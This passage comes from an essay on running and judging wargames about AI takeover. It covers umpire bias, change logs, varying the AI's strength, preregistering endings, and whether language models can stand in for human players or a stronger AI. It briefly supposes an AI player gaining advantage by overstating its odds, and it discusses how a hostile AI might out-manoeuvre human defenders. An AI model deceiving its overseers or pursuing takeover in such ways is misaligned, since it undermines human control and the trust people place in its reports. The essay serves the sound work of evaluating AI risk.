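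This is good evidence for written rules and for counting the rulings behind an ending. It doesn't show that the rulebook was right, as Epstein stresses, because nobody knows the correct result of these actions. A rule can be consistent and still always favour people. His rulebook also relied partly on the odds that players claimed for themselves, so in a live game an AI player who overstated their odds would have gained an advantage.

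A panel of people could replace the single umpire. In a method that Epstein takes from Mouat, everyone writes down the odds independently and reveals them at the same time. Groups of fewer than about twenty then use the median, so one extreme guess has little effect. But in an AI exercise, the extreme guess may come from the only security engineer who understands the attack. The spread of guesses may not reveal such cases. Among Epstein's four models, the spread had almost no correlation with whether a ruling differed from the rulebook's. The models could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

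Neutral umpires are hard to find because almost everyone who knows enough to judge an AI takeover already has a view about how likely one is. Organisers could instead appoint two umpires with opposite expectations, have them rule separately, and publish how often they disagreed. If the umpires disagree on a ruling that decides the game, organisers should report the result as "undecided". This would show readers where the umpires' beliefs determined the ending, though it would not solve the problem of judging an opponent smarter than the umpire.

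### Keeping a log of changes

Umpires often have good reasons to intervene. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, described in 2025 how instructors used language models to help judge a student wargame about Taiwan. The staff sometimes adjusted outcomes so that students would face a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. These adjustments were sensible for teaching, but an analyst who later used the game to estimate ship losses would need to know about them.

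Changes between sessions matter too. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran the AI Futures Project's exercise once without changes, then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare, and later modified the game again to make it "as useful and smooth as possible". These changes may not have weakened the AI, but readers can check only if someone recorded each change and the reason for it.

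Downes-Martin and colleagues propose keeping game data in an independent archive with a change log. For AI exercises, such an archive would allow the most direct test of playability bias, in which organisers run the first draft of a game alongside the final version and compare how often people win. Some of the difference would come from repairs to rules that didn't work, so the log has to distinguish these repairs, such as rewording a card that players misunderstood, from changes made because the AI won too early.

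An umpire may not notice being lenient, so somebody else should keep the log. The working group expected the objection that such safeguards are onerous and expensive, and replied that the burden and expense must be weighed against the importance of the decision the game will inform. A ministry that plans to cite a win rate needs most of the safeguards, but a student workshop can reasonably skip most of them.

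### Running the same scenario at three strengths

None of these steps shows how much the ending depends on the AI's strength. To find out, organisers would have to run the same scenario several times, changing only the AI's strength. Suppose the AI can make 10 copies of itself a week in the weak version, 1,000 in the medium version and 100,000 in the strong one, and that organisers run each version ten times. The results below are invented. The ranges come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples.

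| AI strength | Human wins in 10 runs | 95 per cent range for the long-run human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7 | 40–89% |
| Medium | 5 | 24–76% |
| Strong | 2 | 6–51% |

People's win rate was 50 percentage points higher against the weak AI than against the strong one, but with so few runs, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 74 points. The effect of moving from the weak AI to the medium one is even less certain, and could be anything from a 53-point fall in the human win rate to a 20-point rise. Thirty runs, about as many as the AI Futures Project has reported in total, would therefore show that the AI's strength probably matters, but not how quickly people's chances decline as it increases.

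Establishing a difference in win rates can take many matches. *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of automatic game balancing, reports 120 matches of a strategy game that three of its authors played against two sizes of a small language model. They played in random order without knowing which size they faced. They won 55 of 60 matches against one size and 48 of 60 against the other, a gap of 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12 points.

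Narrowing the margin of error on each comparison to 10 percentage points would take about 190 runs at each strength, or 570 in all. At four hours each, that is 2,280 hours of play. CSIS puts the cost of a typical American military game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. An afternoon game with volunteers costs far less, but few organisers could recruit 570 groups.

Even rough results would let readers apply their own views of how capable the AI is likely to be. A reader who gives the weak, medium and strong versions probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent would get an overall human win rate of 39 per cent from the table, while one who chose 60, 30 and 10 per cent would get 59 per cent. Their disagreement would then be about the AI's abilities, as it should be.

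The comparison works only if the designer changes nothing else between versions. Rebalancing each version would pull all three win rates towards 50 per cent, as in the earlier tuning formula. The umpire also has to decide what 100,000 copies can achieve that 1,000 can't, so the decline may partly reflect the umpire's opinion. The designer can't hide the number of copies from the umpire, but fixed rules for what the copies can do would help.

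### Reporting endings and reasons separately

Organisers can prevent selective reporting by publicly listing each run beforehand and adding its ending afterwards, including runs they abandon. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason. The categories of ending should distinguish an AI takeover from a takeover by one person, a war and an undecided game. Confidentiality is an obstacle if officials take part, although a list of only dates, versions and endings need not identify anyone.

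The players' reasons are worth recording separately. Epstein cites Downes-Martin's argument that the reasoning behind decisions is more valuable than the decisions themselves. If a president refuses to cut the power because no one can say which hospitals would lose it, that reveals a gap in planning whether or not the AI goes on to win. Players who are asked for their reasons only in the debrief already know the ending and may reinterpret their choices to fit it. Each team could instead write two sentences explaining its decision before the umpire rules, which would add a few minutes to each turn.

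### Language models as opponents

Language models could make many of these corrections practical. League and Dawson estimate that models allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months with human players. But they warn that all runs of one model share its biases, so repeating them can give a very precise wrong answer. Organisers could still use models to find which rule most affects the ending, and then use their few human sessions to test that rule.

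*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on one of the fullest trials of an AI model as the enemy. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries play against a Russia controlled by what the report calls "ChatGPT 4.0". The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the NATO players tried to reach a majority decision on their response, and the model chose a single package of Russian actions. A game master checked the model's choices only for obvious errors.

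The model put pressure on the players. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Some players wanted to stay assertive, while others feared losing the public argument.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia also found serious faults in the game's Russia, which they considered too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it raised the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. Its agencies cooperated without delays or corruption. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Wolfe attributes some of these faults to the institute's instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament.

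Some of these faults might matter less if the model were playing a hostile AI, which could well be calm and well coordinated. But the trial assessed only whether the model played Russia believably. Nobody kept score, and no human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the trial doesn't show whether the model was a stronger or weaker opponent than a human team.

Researchers have mostly used Snow Globe, another well-known system, to test something else. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, built it to run open-ended wargames with language models. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published by the CIA, describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. The assistants ran on GPT-4o and had personalities such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. Three-quarters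 of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Since three-quarters of six is not a whole number, at least one player probably didn't answer.

This supports giving assistants to the people who play governments and the AI, but it doesn't test an AI opponent. The preparations are more relevant to playability bias, because a smaller model, Mistral 7B, kept drifting towards diplomacy even when its assigned personality called for something else. If such a model played a hostile AI, it might go easy on the humans without any designer asking for that. Brennan and colleagues found this drift less pronounced in a larger model.

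### How models compare with human players

Studies from 2026 suggest that models are poor substitutes even for ordinary human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had the same briefings and options in four crisis simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. With three to six options for each decision, random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

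A mismatch does not mean that the model chose badly, because another group of students might also have disagreed with the first. The models' explanations are more informative. They emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, which is a drawback when the player's role is to plot a takeover.

Other studies found the opposite tendency. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models also reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded. The direction of the bias varies with the model, the instructions and the game, so organisers can't apply a standard correction.

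People also did better than the models in a contest with a clear winner. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides its forces among several battlefields and wins those where it has committed more. The models' plans were plausible but less well suited to what their opponents did. The study concludes that the models were "not reliable substitutes for human subjects".

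### Why today's model can't stand in for a stronger one

Models improve quickly, and a newer one might win that tournament. It would still be standing in for a much stronger AI, like the club player choosing moves for a chess engine, and would miss moves that the stronger AI could find. A model acting as umpire has the same limit, and if it also plays the AI, it may miss the same moves in both roles.

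A defeat is also hard to interpret. The model may have failed to find a winning plan, or its safety training may have made it less likely to carry one out. It may also have followed cautious instructions, as the Arctic model seems to have done. An AI with greater abilities and goals of its own might have none of these limitations.

A victory by the AI would be more informative. If a current model repeatedly beat well-staffed human teams under rules that both sides considered fair, a stronger AI would presumably beat them too. Organisers could also replay the same scenario with each new model, as the experts at the Army War College suggested, to see whether people's chances of winning decline. The trend would be useful, but extending it to an AI far more capable than the latest model would still be guesswork.

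### What to ask about an exercise's ending

Someone who can't answer the questions below can still learn from the gaps and options an exercise uncovered, but should be wary of treating its ending as a forecast.

- Did the players reach the ending through their own actions, or did a script, a die or a closing discussion supply it?
- Who played the AI, and how much time, help and information did they have compared with the government's side?
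- What could people no longer do because of when the game started, and what might have happened after it stopped?
- How often did the designers expect people to win before the first trial, and what did they change afterwards?
- Which rulings decided the game, and would an umpire with the opposite view of AI have made them?
- What counted as a human win? A pause that might collapse and a dictator with an obedient AI are both doubtful cases.
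- How many times did the organisers run this version, and have they published every ending?
- Would the plan that saved people still have worked if the AI had acted ten times as fast?
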